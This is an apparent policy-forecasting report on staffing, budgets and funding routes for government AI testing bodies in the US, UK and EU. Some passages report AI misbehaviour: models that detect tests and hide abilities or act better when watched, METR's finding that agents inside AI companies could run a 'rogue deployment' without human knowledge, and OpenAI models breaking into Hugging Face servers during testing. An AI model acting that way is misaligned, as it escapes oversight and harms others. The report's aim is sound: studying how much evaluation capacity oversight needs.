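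By September, about 250 prospective CISA recruits were waiting for security clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If all of them start and nobody else leaves, CISA will have replaced a quarter of its losses. Andersen gave priority to operational teams and regional offices, so few of the recruits are likely to test AI models. Forecasters should expect CISA's headcount to rise in 2027 but should not count that as growth in AI oversight.

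The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, was shrinking too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that ODNI put a senior official on leave in June, and that staff on loan from other agencies were thought to have returned to them. Losing borrowed staff weakens coordination without reducing the total number of intelligence officers. If an AI specialist returned from ODNI to the NSA, the move would appear as a cut at ODNI but not as a gain at the NSA, which does not publish its headcount.

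### Forecasting from classified budgets

The United States publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending, and Britain publishes one combined figure for its three intelligence agencies. These figures could include funding for a team of a hundred AI testers without showing it, so a forecaster has to rely on four kinds of public evidence.

Job notices are the most direct evidence of growing capacity at national-security agencies. The useful ones are for jobs that require experience in testing AI models and a high clearance. Notices don't cover contractors or people who transfer from other teams, and an agency can advertise for a "computer scientist" without describing the work. They also appear well before capacity grows, as CISA's queue of recruits awaiting clearance shows.

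Unclassified budget lines are more exact but rarely match the activity of interest. Kessler's bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, but that money would also pay for policing exports of chips and many other goods. A missing line can also be informative. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the order relies on existing appropriations. Until a request appears, it is safest to assume that the agencies are lending staff to the new tasks.

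Reorganisations show where authority is going. The NSA's control over the "covered" label is better evidence of its growing role than speeches are. But a reorganisation can move existing staff between offices without adding anyone, so it should change forecasts of influence more than forecasts of staff numbers.

Testimony and public remarks reveal more about whether a capability exists than about its size. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not say which companies had agreed. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* reported that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, had built a cluster of AI chips for testing models, according to its head. The cluster tests models the office itself uses, so it is not oversight of frontier companies.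 Confirmation hearings can reveal even less. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), the nominee to lead the NSA promised to "rigorously manage resources" and look after the workforce.

Forecasters can learn even from records the government refuses to disclose. The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. Officials were therefore running some form of early access more than a month before they finished the framework. Several messages may concern the same model, so the number of messages does not show how many models were involved.

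An invented example shows how wide the error is. Suppose a forecaster finds 100 relevant job notices at the NSA, assumes 1.5 hires per notice, and guesses that 40 per cent of those hired test frontier models:

100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60 people

Suppose also that each of the three numbers is accurate only to within a factor of two, with 90 per cent confidence, and that the errors are independent. For a product, the errors combine as

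2^√3 ≈ 3.3

so the 90 per cent range runs from 60 ÷ 3.3 to 60 × 3.3, or about 18 to 200 people. The top of the range is 11 times the bottom. For CAISI, whose funding is roughly known, the range of 12 to 40 technical staff has a top only about three times the bottom.

Growth is even harder to estimate if each year's errors are independent, because the ratio between two such estimates is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5, which would easily hide a doubling. If the method makes the same error each year, such as always missing contractors, much of the error cancels out when the years are compared. It is therefore better to repeat one crude method than to improve it every year, and to trust the direction of change more than the level.

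Leaks do not solve the problem. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove some 1,300 people. CISA eventually lost nearly 1,000 employees, so the planned figure was about 30 per cent higher than the actual loss, or somewhat less if it included contractors. A leak about the NSA deserves a wider margin of error, because CISA is largely unclassified and several news organisations were following its cuts.

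### Whether oversight belongs there

Supporters of a security-led system first point to the agencies' knowledge and security clearances. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The best argument for giving the agencies a role is that a civilian centre cannot recreate what the NSA knows about undisclosed software flaws.

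Security agencies have far larger budgets than CAISI and can move staff without a public vote, but the June order brought no new funds, so any AI testers would take resources from other work. The argument that these agencies' money adds oversight capacity is therefore weaker than it looks. The argument that their authority adds capacity is weaker still, because the June letter came from Commerce, a civilian department, and the order lets the NSA label a model but not stop its release.

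Critics object mainly to the secrecy. Protect Democracy contrasts the framework with the response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report and two independent groups published their own analyses. But outside researchers still cannot tell whether the government tests for the same failure. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could quietly give allies early access to a model and deny it to opponents. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out.

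Much of this disagreement disappears if the tests stay secret and the rules for review are public. Publishing the NSA's hacking tests would let developers train models to pass them and could reveal flaws to attackers. Publishing who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a company can appeal would do neither, and Protect Democracy asked only for this kind of information. Legislators can write this division into law without moving any staff.

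Republican senator Ted Budd has proposed a similar split. In a June letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible, noting that CAISI's public tests had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models. Britain already works roughly this way. The arrangement depends on the security agency sharing what it finds, but the June order only requires the NSA to consult.

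## How much capacity the work requires

If Congress doubled CAISI's funding over three years but its work grew fourfold, CAISI would cover half the share of the work that it did before. A growth forecast is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how much capacity the work requires. The most detailed public estimate for CAISI comes from the same Institute for Progress (IFP) cost model that gave the figure of 33 staff for fiscal 2026.

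### From a task list to a budget

NIST counts seventeen tasks for CAISI in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, ranging from AI security research to analysis of global competition. IFP combined these with the Commerce Secretary's instructions to CAISI, sorted them into four workstreams and decided how many people each would need.

The table shows the version of CAISI that IFP calls "equipped", which could carry out every task. The staff numbers are each sum divided by IFP's figure of $350,000 per person.

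| Workstream | Typical tasks | Staff cost | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring expertise into government | Hire leading researchers, run hackathons, join defence research projects | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | Build tests for weapons risks and back doors, write standards for secure data centres | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | Test new American and foreign models, study how other countries use AI | $13.7 million | 39 |
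| Share findings and coordinate | Attend international standards bodies, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | | $52.0 million | 149 |

These 149 people need managers and support staff. At IFP's ratio of one support employee for every six to ten others, that adds 15 to 25 people and brings the payroll to between $57.2 million and $60.7 million. IFP's additions for overhead (10 per cent), contracts (10 per cent) and compute (8 per cent) again multiply this by 1.298:

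$57.2 million × 1.298 = $74 million

$60.7 million × 1.298 = $79 million

IFP's own total is "up to $84 million", which is $5 million to $10 million more than the stated ratios give. A total of $84 million implies a staff of 185, with 36 people in leadership and support, or about one for every four others. IFP may have counted leaders and briefing staff on top of the support ratio. The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the $84 million is best read as the top of the estimate.

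The minimal version, which IFP calls "limited", would cost $26 million. By the same arithmetic, it would have 57 staff, about 50 of them working directly on the tasks. They could run basic evaluations on new models and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with foreign partners or industry. CAISI had an estimated 33 staff in fiscal 2026, well short of even the limited centre's 57. Its $15 million was 58 per cent of the cost of the limited centre and 18 per cent of the cost of the equipped one. The $10 million a year that ABC News reported in November would cover 38 per cent of the limited centre's cost and 12 per cent of the equipped centre's.

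Several of IFP's assumptions could change the total. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate of $350,000 overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also expects other departments to share the work of building chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and it assigns few people to measuring general abilities because companies already do that well. Its largest assumption is that a finished test will last for years, so the 70 people who build evaluations can move to other work once their tests are done. If models outgrow the tests within a year, those people will never be free to move.

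UK AISI's $89 million does not independently confirm IFP's $84 million, because IFP checked its staffing against UK AISI, among others. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, separately estimates that an expanded centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. That plan includes dedicated high-security computing facilities, which IFP does not price separately. If the government spread the set-up cost over five years, it would need about $98 million to $210 million a year.

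### The $850 million comparison

IFP also argues that its figure is modest by British standards. If the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on its centre as Britain spends on UK AISI, IFP says, it would spend $850 million a year. The sum is a proportion:

US equivalent = (UK AISI budget ÷ UK spending) × US spending

The exchange rate does not matter, because the first part is a fraction of British money. The choice of spending totals matters a great deal. In round figures for 2025-26, British public spending was about £1,350 billion, including roughly £650 billion of departmental budgets. American federal spending was about $7,000 billion. Of that, Congress sets about $1,850 billion each year through appropriations, and most of the rest goes on pensions, health insurance and debt interest. With UK AISI's budget at £66 million, the results are:

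| British total | American total | US equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental, £650 billion | Annual appropriations, $1,850 billion | $190 million |
| All public spending, £1,350 billion | All federal spending, $7,000 billion | $340 million |
| All public spending, £1,350 billion | Federal, state and local spending, $11,000 billion | $540 million |
| Departmental, £650 billion | All federal spending, $7,000 billion | $710 million |
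| Departmental, day-to-day only, £520 billion | All federal spending, $7,000 billion | $890 million |

More exact totals would change each result by a few per cent, but the choice of totals changes it more than fourfold. IFP's $850 million falls between the results in the last two rows, which both compare a British total that leaves out state pensions and debt interest with an American total that includes them. IFP's article does not show which totals it used, but a mismatch of this kind would explain its figure. The first three rows are fairer comparisons, but none is exact because American states and cities pay for many services that the British government funds centrally.

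A sensible range is therefore $190 million to $540 million. Even the low end is nearly 13 times CAISI's $15 million, so IFP is right that Britain makes a much larger effort for its size. But the comparison doesn't measure how much capacity a country needs. Testing a model for biological risk takes about the same work in a large country as in a small one, and spending five times as much on pensions does not mean a country needs five times as many testers.

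### Why the need grows

A testing body's workload is roughly the number of models times the number of tests per model times the labour per test, and all three can grow.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, but expects the volume of assessments to rise if model versions and internal deployments multiply. Khan analyses an OpenAI plan that would require the centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. If the centre missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a staff shortage would lead directly to the release of untested models.

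Suppose developers release 20 covered versions a year and each evaluation takes ten people six weeks, or 60 person-weeks. Evaluating all 20 would take 1,200 person-weeks, which is about 27 full-time staff at 45 working weeks a year. A centre with 15 evaluators could finish 11, and the other nine would be released untested. Demand could also be uneven across the year. If four companies each submitted a model in the same week with a six-week deadline, the centre would need 40 evaluators at once.

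Tests are getting longer too. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace they grow about tenfold in a year:

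2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

A test that every new model passes no longer shows how capable the models are, so evaluators have to write longer tasks and often pay people to attempt them for comparison. If three people each attempted 100 tasks of 27 hours, the work would take 8,100 hours, or 4.5 working years. Tasks ten times as long would take 45 working years, more than CAISI's entire estimated staff could work in one year. A forum comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions several researcher-years spent on an incomplete set of tasks, which is informal evidence but consistent with this arithmetic. Longer attempts also produce more text to review. IFP notes that evaluators already work through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether a failure was genuine or caused by a faulty question.

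However, the need for capacity will probably not grow tenfold a year. Evaluators can use fewer tasks, or estimate a task's difficulty without paying anyone to complete it. Once a model has clearly passed a danger threshold, its exact time horizon matters less to a government than whether the company's safeguards hold.

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 5 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90 per cent of test runs as tests, evaluators will see the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs. They will need ten times as many runs to collect the same number of cases, and could easily conclude that the model is safe. More runs mostly require more compute. The extra labour goes into building realistic test environments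 and studying the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. This problem affects tests for loss of control most, because they measure how a model tends to behave.

New laws would add other kinds of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The last two principles would limit how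 fast AI could help build its successors and how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

IFP's estimate covers almost none of this, because the AI Action Plan recommends tasks without making them legal duties. Embedding four government evaluators at each of five developers would take 20 people, about 60 per cent of CAISI's estimated staff. Blocking a release would also require lawyers, and evidence strong enough to survive an appeal. Amodei suggested a waiting period before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" could be used to improve later models, so someone would have to decide what counts as significantly greater. Some duties would save work, because officials could demand documents instead of negotiating for them. The proposals would still increase the capacity needed overall, but they may not become law. One academic told Stanton that the Trump administration would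 veto any such bill.

### AI agents as evaluators

As AI advances, tests take longer, but AI agents can also do more of the testing. Agents can write the software that runs an evaluation, repeat the evaluation on each new model and search the transcripts for signs of cheating. In IFP's equipped centre, the 39 people who monitor AI and run evaluations do most of this work, along with some of the 70 who build the evaluations. If agents took over half of the work of the 39 and a quarter of the work of the 70, the centre would need about 37 fewer people and save about $17 million a year, before the cost of the agents.

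The evidence for going further is weak so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Deciding what a government should worry about, and whether a test would reveal it, is harder to check. At the current rate of progress, this result could be out of date within a year, so a forecast to 2028 should not treat it as permanent.

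An evaluator that relies on AI agents also takes on new risks. An agent may share the blind spots of the model it is testing, particularly if the same company built both, so people have to audit a sample of its judgements. The company that supplies the agent can also withdraw it. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and a testing centre whose agents ran on that model would have lost much of its capacity the same day.

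### Private auditors

Governments can also leave much of the testing to private organisations and supervise them. The draft Great American AI Act takes this approach, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Private firms can also build the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale produced DualChem, which tests AI models for chemistry risks and is meant to help government agencies.

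METR has shown that an outside group can do serious work if companies give it access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

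The companies set the terms of that access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic could redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The public can read the conclusion but cannot check it. A law could require the auditor to give the full version to a regulator, but the regulator would then need staff who could understand it.

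Khan also objects that few organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI, so the state would have to help create the profession it planned to rely on, and that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Khan adds that private assessors make most sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, as with the cloud services that American agencies buy. With only about five developers to assess, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

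Khan's argument about numbers is persuasive for now, but it weakens if each developer produces many versions and the law also covers internal models. A mixed system would cope better with the larger number of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes one in which the government does the main checking, accredits private verifiers and assigns them to particular risks.

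The state would still need many staff if private auditors did the evaluations. In the earlier example, evaluating 20 model versions required 27 state evaluators. If private auditors did all 20 evaluations, the state might repeat one in five to check their quality, which would take five or six people. If another ten licensed the auditors and read their reports, the state would need about 15 people instead of 27. The staff who repeated evaluations would have to be as skilled as the auditors, and the government would probably still run tests that use classified information.

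### A range for 2028

A forecaster can combine these influences in one formula:

testing staff needed = present need × growth in workload × state's share ÷ growth in output per person

The present need is 109 people, the number IFP's equipped centre would employ to build and run evaluations. The centre's other staff stay at 76 in this example. Each employee costs $454,000 a year, including overhead, contracts and compute. The three sets of inputs below are illustrative guesses for the end of 2028.

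| Case | Workload | Output per person | State's share | Total staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | × 1.5 | × 2 | 60% | 125 | $57 million |
| Middle | × 2 | × 1.5 | 80% | 192 | $87 million |
| High | × 4 | × 1.5 | 100% | 367 | $167 million |

In the middle case the workload doubles, but the centre needs only seven more people than the 185 in IFP's equipped version, because agents and auditors handle almost all the extra work. In the high case no auditors share the work, and output per person rises far more slowly than the workload. The President's request of $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027 would cover 47 per cent of the low estimate and 16 per cent of the high one.

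## Forecasting budgets

The range of $57 million to $167 million a year for 2028 is several times what the American centre now receives. How fast a government can close such a gap depends on who can change its budget. A British chancellor can increase UK AISI's funding in a single announcement. In the United States, an increase must go through the White House, both chambers of Congress and their committees. In the EU, even a small increase in staff usually has to wait for the next annual budget.

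### How money reaches the American centre

The federal budget process begins well over a year before the money arrives. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own version to the White House budget office, and the president then submits a budget to Congress. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP puts the request at $27 million, a difference too small to affect a forecast.

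Officials wrote that request before Anthropic released Mythos, so it reflects an earlier view of the danger. The fiscal 2028 request, due in early 2027, will be the first written after the events of summer 2026.

The 2027 request also cuts the account that pays for CAISI. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Excluding CAISI, it would fall from $832.9 million to $701.2 million, a 16 per cent cut. Congress may therefore trim the centre's increase to protect the other programmes, even if nobody objects to the centre.

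The $20 million figure for the centre comes from an authorization bill, which provides no money itself. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee unanimously approved $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

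The White House has been sympathetic to more funding but has not committed to a figure. In July its science director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Obernolte said the real need was close to $100 million a year.

Obernolte could pursue that sum through the Great American AI Act, the broader draft he leads with Democrat Lori Trahan, but this would still only authorize the money. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If opponents of that provision block the draft, the centre's authorization will fail too. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.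 The Science Committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

The centre can receive money without an authorization, and it got $10 million that way in each of the last three fiscal years. An authorization of $20 million could limit its funding, because the president has already requested more than that. House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level, although leaders often waive those rules.

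Appropriations provide the actual money. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its 2027 bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies on 15 May. The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The summary by its Republican members, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the centre.

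The centre received only about half of one per cent of NIST's total in 2026, so that total is a poor guide to the centre's budget. Forecasters can look for the centre's amount in the NIST passage of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which accompanies the bill and tells agencies how to divide their money. Those working from the summary alone should spread probability over several amounts, then narrow the range after checking that passage.

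The wording of that passage matters as much as the sum. The 2026 statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to new work through the centre. An April letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), confirms that the $10 million was part of the $55 million. Because "up to" sets only a ceiling, a 2027 statement with "no less than $15 million" might protect the centre's funding better than one with "up to $28 million".

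Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by 1 October, so it passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies funded at roughly last year's rate. The House cleared the current one on 1 September (Roll Call, 2026, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*), and it expires on 11 December. By 7 December negotiators had no deal on what would follow, and the Senate was due to hold a procedural vote that evening (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Another extension is more likely than a full set of spending bills. The administration suggested extending funding to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress passes nothing, agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026.

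A stopgap does more than delay an increase. From 1 October to 31 March the centre would receive about half of $10 million. If Congress then approved $28 million for the full year, the centre would have $23 million to spend in six months:

$23 million ÷ 6 = $3.8 million a month

That is more than four times its rate under the stopgap. It could not hire that fast, so it would spend more on contracts and compute or carry money over to the following year, which NIST's laboratory account normally allows. A late appropriation will therefore probably show up in staff numbers about a year later.

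Lawmakers can write exceptions for particular programmes into a stopgap funding bill. The White House's list for December includes defence, missile defence and wildfires. An exception for the AI centre would be a strong sign that the centre is a priority, because it would give the centre more money before Congress settled anything else.

The centre does not receive its money as soon as the president signs the appropriation. Gates and Szakal show that the executive branch then reviews NIST's spending plan. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend what Congress gave them. The foundation campaigns for research funding, but the Senate bills support its account, since they contain stronger reporting requirements in response to this concern.

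| Amount for the centre | Origin | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 act and statement | Appropriation | Sets the rate under the stopgap |
| $27 million to $28 million | President's fiscal 2027 budget | Request | Congress has not decided |
| $20 million a year | House Science Committee bill | Authorization | Passed committee; lapses in January unless enacted |
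| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment | Authorization | Withdrawn |

### An expected value for fiscal 2027

An expected value is the sum of the possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. The first uncertainty for the centre is whether Congress passes new appropriations for these agencies or extends last year's funding to the end of September. Congress chose a full-year extension for them in three of the 20 fiscal years from 2007 to 2026 (2007, 2011 and 2025), a base rate of 15 per cent. The estimate here is higher, at 30 per cent, because of divided government and two funding lapses already this year.

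The other 70 per cent is the chance that Congress passes new appropriations. Three flat years suggest that funding could easily stay at $10 million. The House authorization makes $20 million a natural compromise, and the president's request supports $28 million. A larger sum, represented here by $60 million, would probably require a serious incident or a deal on wider AI legislation. If Congress passes new appropriations, a reasonable split is 30 per cent for each of the three lower amounts and 10 per cent for the largest.

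| Outcome | Probability | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-year extension | 30% | $10 million | $3.0 million |
| New act, flat funding | 21% | $10 million | $2.1 million |
| New act, compromise | 21% | $20 million | $4.2 million |
| New act, request granted | 21% | $28 million | $5.9 million |
| New act, large increase | 7% | $60 million | $4.2 million |
| Total | 100% | | $19.4 million |

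The expected appropriation is almost double the current one, but the most likely outcome, at 51 per cent, is no increase. Someone planning grants across many such bodies can use the average, while someone deciding whether to take a job at this one should give more weight to the even chance of flat funding.

The expected value is fairly sensitive to the unlikely large increase. Raising the chance of a full-year extension from 30 to 50 per cent lowers the expected value to $16.7 million. Doubling the chance of $60 million, and reducing the chance of flat funding under a new act to match, raises it to $22.9 million. The Senate committee's figure should change the middle rows most. A figure near $28 million would move the compromise upward, and a figure of $10 million would make flat funding much more likely.

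These numbers also help forecast fiscal 2028, the year covered by the American money question. The chance of more than $20 million in 2027 is 28 per cent. By the following year, Congress will have had a request written after the Mythos dispute and more time to respond to it, so 45 per cent is reasonable if a final law is in place by the deadline of 31 March 2028. Congress met the equivalent deadline for these agencies in nine of the ten fiscal years from 2017 to 2026, so the overall chance is 0.9 times 0.45, or about 40 per cent.

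### Britain's multi-year plan

In Britain, the Treasury sets each department's spending for several years at a time in a spending review, and the department divides its total among its programmes. Parliament votes on these budgets every year but almost never changes them, and no law guarantees UK AISI a minimum. Its budget therefore depends on a few ministers, who can raise or cut it quickly.

The 2025 plan provides a flat £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. With inflation at 2 per cent, £60 million in the last year would buy what £56.5 million buys in the first. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million without specifying the years, so the growth rate now depends on how it spreads that money over time.

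The table shows the budget in millions of pounds under several readings. Average annual growth over the four years from the 2025-26 budget of £66 million is (final budget ÷ 66)^(1/4) − 1.

| Reading of the £120 million | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan, no addition | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −2.4% |
| Four equal years from 2026-27 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 8.1% |
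| Three equal years from 2027-28 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.9% |
| Three rising years: 20, 40, 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 16.1% |
| Two equal years from 2027-28 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 | −2.4% |
| £120 million in every year from 2027-28 | 60 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 28.5% |

Average growth can hide large temporary changes in a budget. If the institute spent the addition over two years, its budget would double and then halve, but its average growth would be the same as if it had never received the money. The temporary increase would pay for chips and outside research, but it would be a poor basis for permanent jobs, since managers would know the money was about to end.

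The extra £120 million most plausibly covers the three years from 2027-28 to 2029-30. The announcement came almost seven months into the 2026-27 financial year, and the 2025 review set investment budgets, which include research, up to 2029-30. The sum is unlikely to be annual, because the Treasury did not describe it that way.

That leaves the British money question, whether the plan for 2028-29 exceeds £100 million, close to its threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives 55 per cent to the three-year readings, which both produce exactly £100 million, and 15 per cent to the four-year reading. The remaining 30 per cent goes to the two readings that exceed the threshold. The 2027 spending review could then change the plan. If it lifts three in ten of the borderline cases above £100 million and drags two in ten of the higher cases below it, the probability is:

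0.55 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.8 = about 40 per cent

For now, a sensible range for 2028-29 is £90 million to £120 million, the bottom of which is 50% above the old plan. A published breakdown of the £120 million would change this estimate more than any ministerial speech.

### Posts and ceilings in the European Union

The EU limits spending and staff posts separately. A seven-year budget caps broad categories of spending, including administration. The member states must approve it unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. Within those caps, the member states and the Parliament agree on a budget each year. The annual budget includes an establishment plan, a table that limits how many permanent and temporary posts the Commission may fill at each grade.

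The establishment plan does not assign posts to the EU AI Office. The Commission can give the office more of its existing posts, but another department then has fewer. Adding 40 people for AI enforcement would take about one in 800 of the Commission's roughly 32,000 staff. That is a small amount for the EU, so the main obstacle is competition among the Commission's departments.

The Commission can get around the limit on posts by hiring contract staff, whom it pays from an annual sum outside the establishment plan. The AI Office's openings for 2027 look like jobs of this type, since they have one-year contracts and a six-year maximum. Contract jobs are easier to create and cancel than permanent posts.

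EU budgets adjust slowly to new events because they follow a fixed annual calendar. The Commission drafts the budget in the first half of the year, the institutions usually settle it in November, and spending starts in January. An incident in September 2026 would come too late for the first draft of the 2027 budget. The Commission can amend its draft in the autumn or propose changes during the year, but funding for most new staff still has to wait for the next annual budget. If the institutions fail to agree on a budget, the EU can spend only about a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, similar to stopgap funding in the US.

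A larger change is possible in 2028, when the next seven-year budget begins. Its negotiators will deal mainly with farming, poorer regions and defence, so AI enforcement is unlikely to decide the outcome. If they miss the deadline, the 2027 ceilings continue. A reasonable forecast is at most the 40 planned posts in 2027, and anything from almost no growth to a faster expansion in 2028.

### Money from inside NIST and from donors

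Commerce officials could enlarge the American centre without waiting for new appropriations. The closest source is the rest of NIST's AI money, about $45 million in 2026. Moving a third of it would give the centre another $15 million, more than doubling its appropriation. But NIST would do less of its other AI research, so the government's total capacity would grow by much less than the centre's budget. Congress also indicated its intent by writing "up to $10 million". Officials would have to notify the appropriations committees of a large transfer, and the committees could retaliate in the next bill.

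IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 per cent of the wider research account, so they could move money from it to the AI centre. But the president also wants to cut that account, and a laboratory that has just lost 16 per cent of its money will resist losing more to the centre.

The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time needs. It could buy computers or a secure test facility, but it is a bad way to pay salaries, which continue after the money has gone. Other agencies can also buy tests from the centre or lend it staff, but they would choose work that served their own needs. IFP judges that such stopgaps could not support even its minimal version of the centre.

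The proposed EPIC Act would create a charitable foundation to support NIST. Companies and philanthropists could fund fellowships and joint projects through it, but Congress would still have to fund the core work. The foundation would not depend on the annual appropriations calendar, but some of the most likely donors develop the models that the centre tests.

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a large study of moderate drinking to which alcohol companies had pledged money through the agency's foundation. An internal review found that staff had sought the companies' support and that these contacts cast doubt on the study's design. Donations from frontier developers could create a similar problem for AI testing. It would be safer to bar such donations, or to let developers pay only into a general fund whose projects they could not choose. Either rule would probably reduce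 donations.

### Fees on companies

Governments could also charge frontier companies for their own supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this with drug companies since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2026, companies generally paid about $4.7 million for each new drug application that included clinical data. Fees now fund well over half of the FDA's work reviewing human drugs. The FDA used them to hire many more reviewers, and typical review times fell from more than two years to about one.

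A similar fee could cover the American centre's costs. If the centre evaluated 20 model versions a year at a total cost of $84 million, it would need to charge $4.2 million per version, slightly less than the drug fee.

The comparison has a serious weakness. Companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States, but the centre's tests are voluntary, so a fee would give developers a reason to refuse them. Congress would first have to make testing compulsory, or else charge every frontier developer whether or not it took part. It would also have to let the centre keep the money, since federal fees otherwise go to the Treasury. UK AISI has no power to charge developers either, so a compulsory British fee would need an act of Parliament.

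The EU's Digital Services Act offers a closer precedent for an AI fee. Under the act, the Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the charge, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the existing fees stand while the Commission corrected this. The AI Act has no equivalent charge, so the EU AI Office would need new legislation to collect one.

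An agency funded by industry fees risks becoming dependent on that industry. The FDA must seek renewal of its fees every five years, and it first negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The concern applies strongly to AI, where a test for hidden behaviour may unexpectedly need extra weeks.

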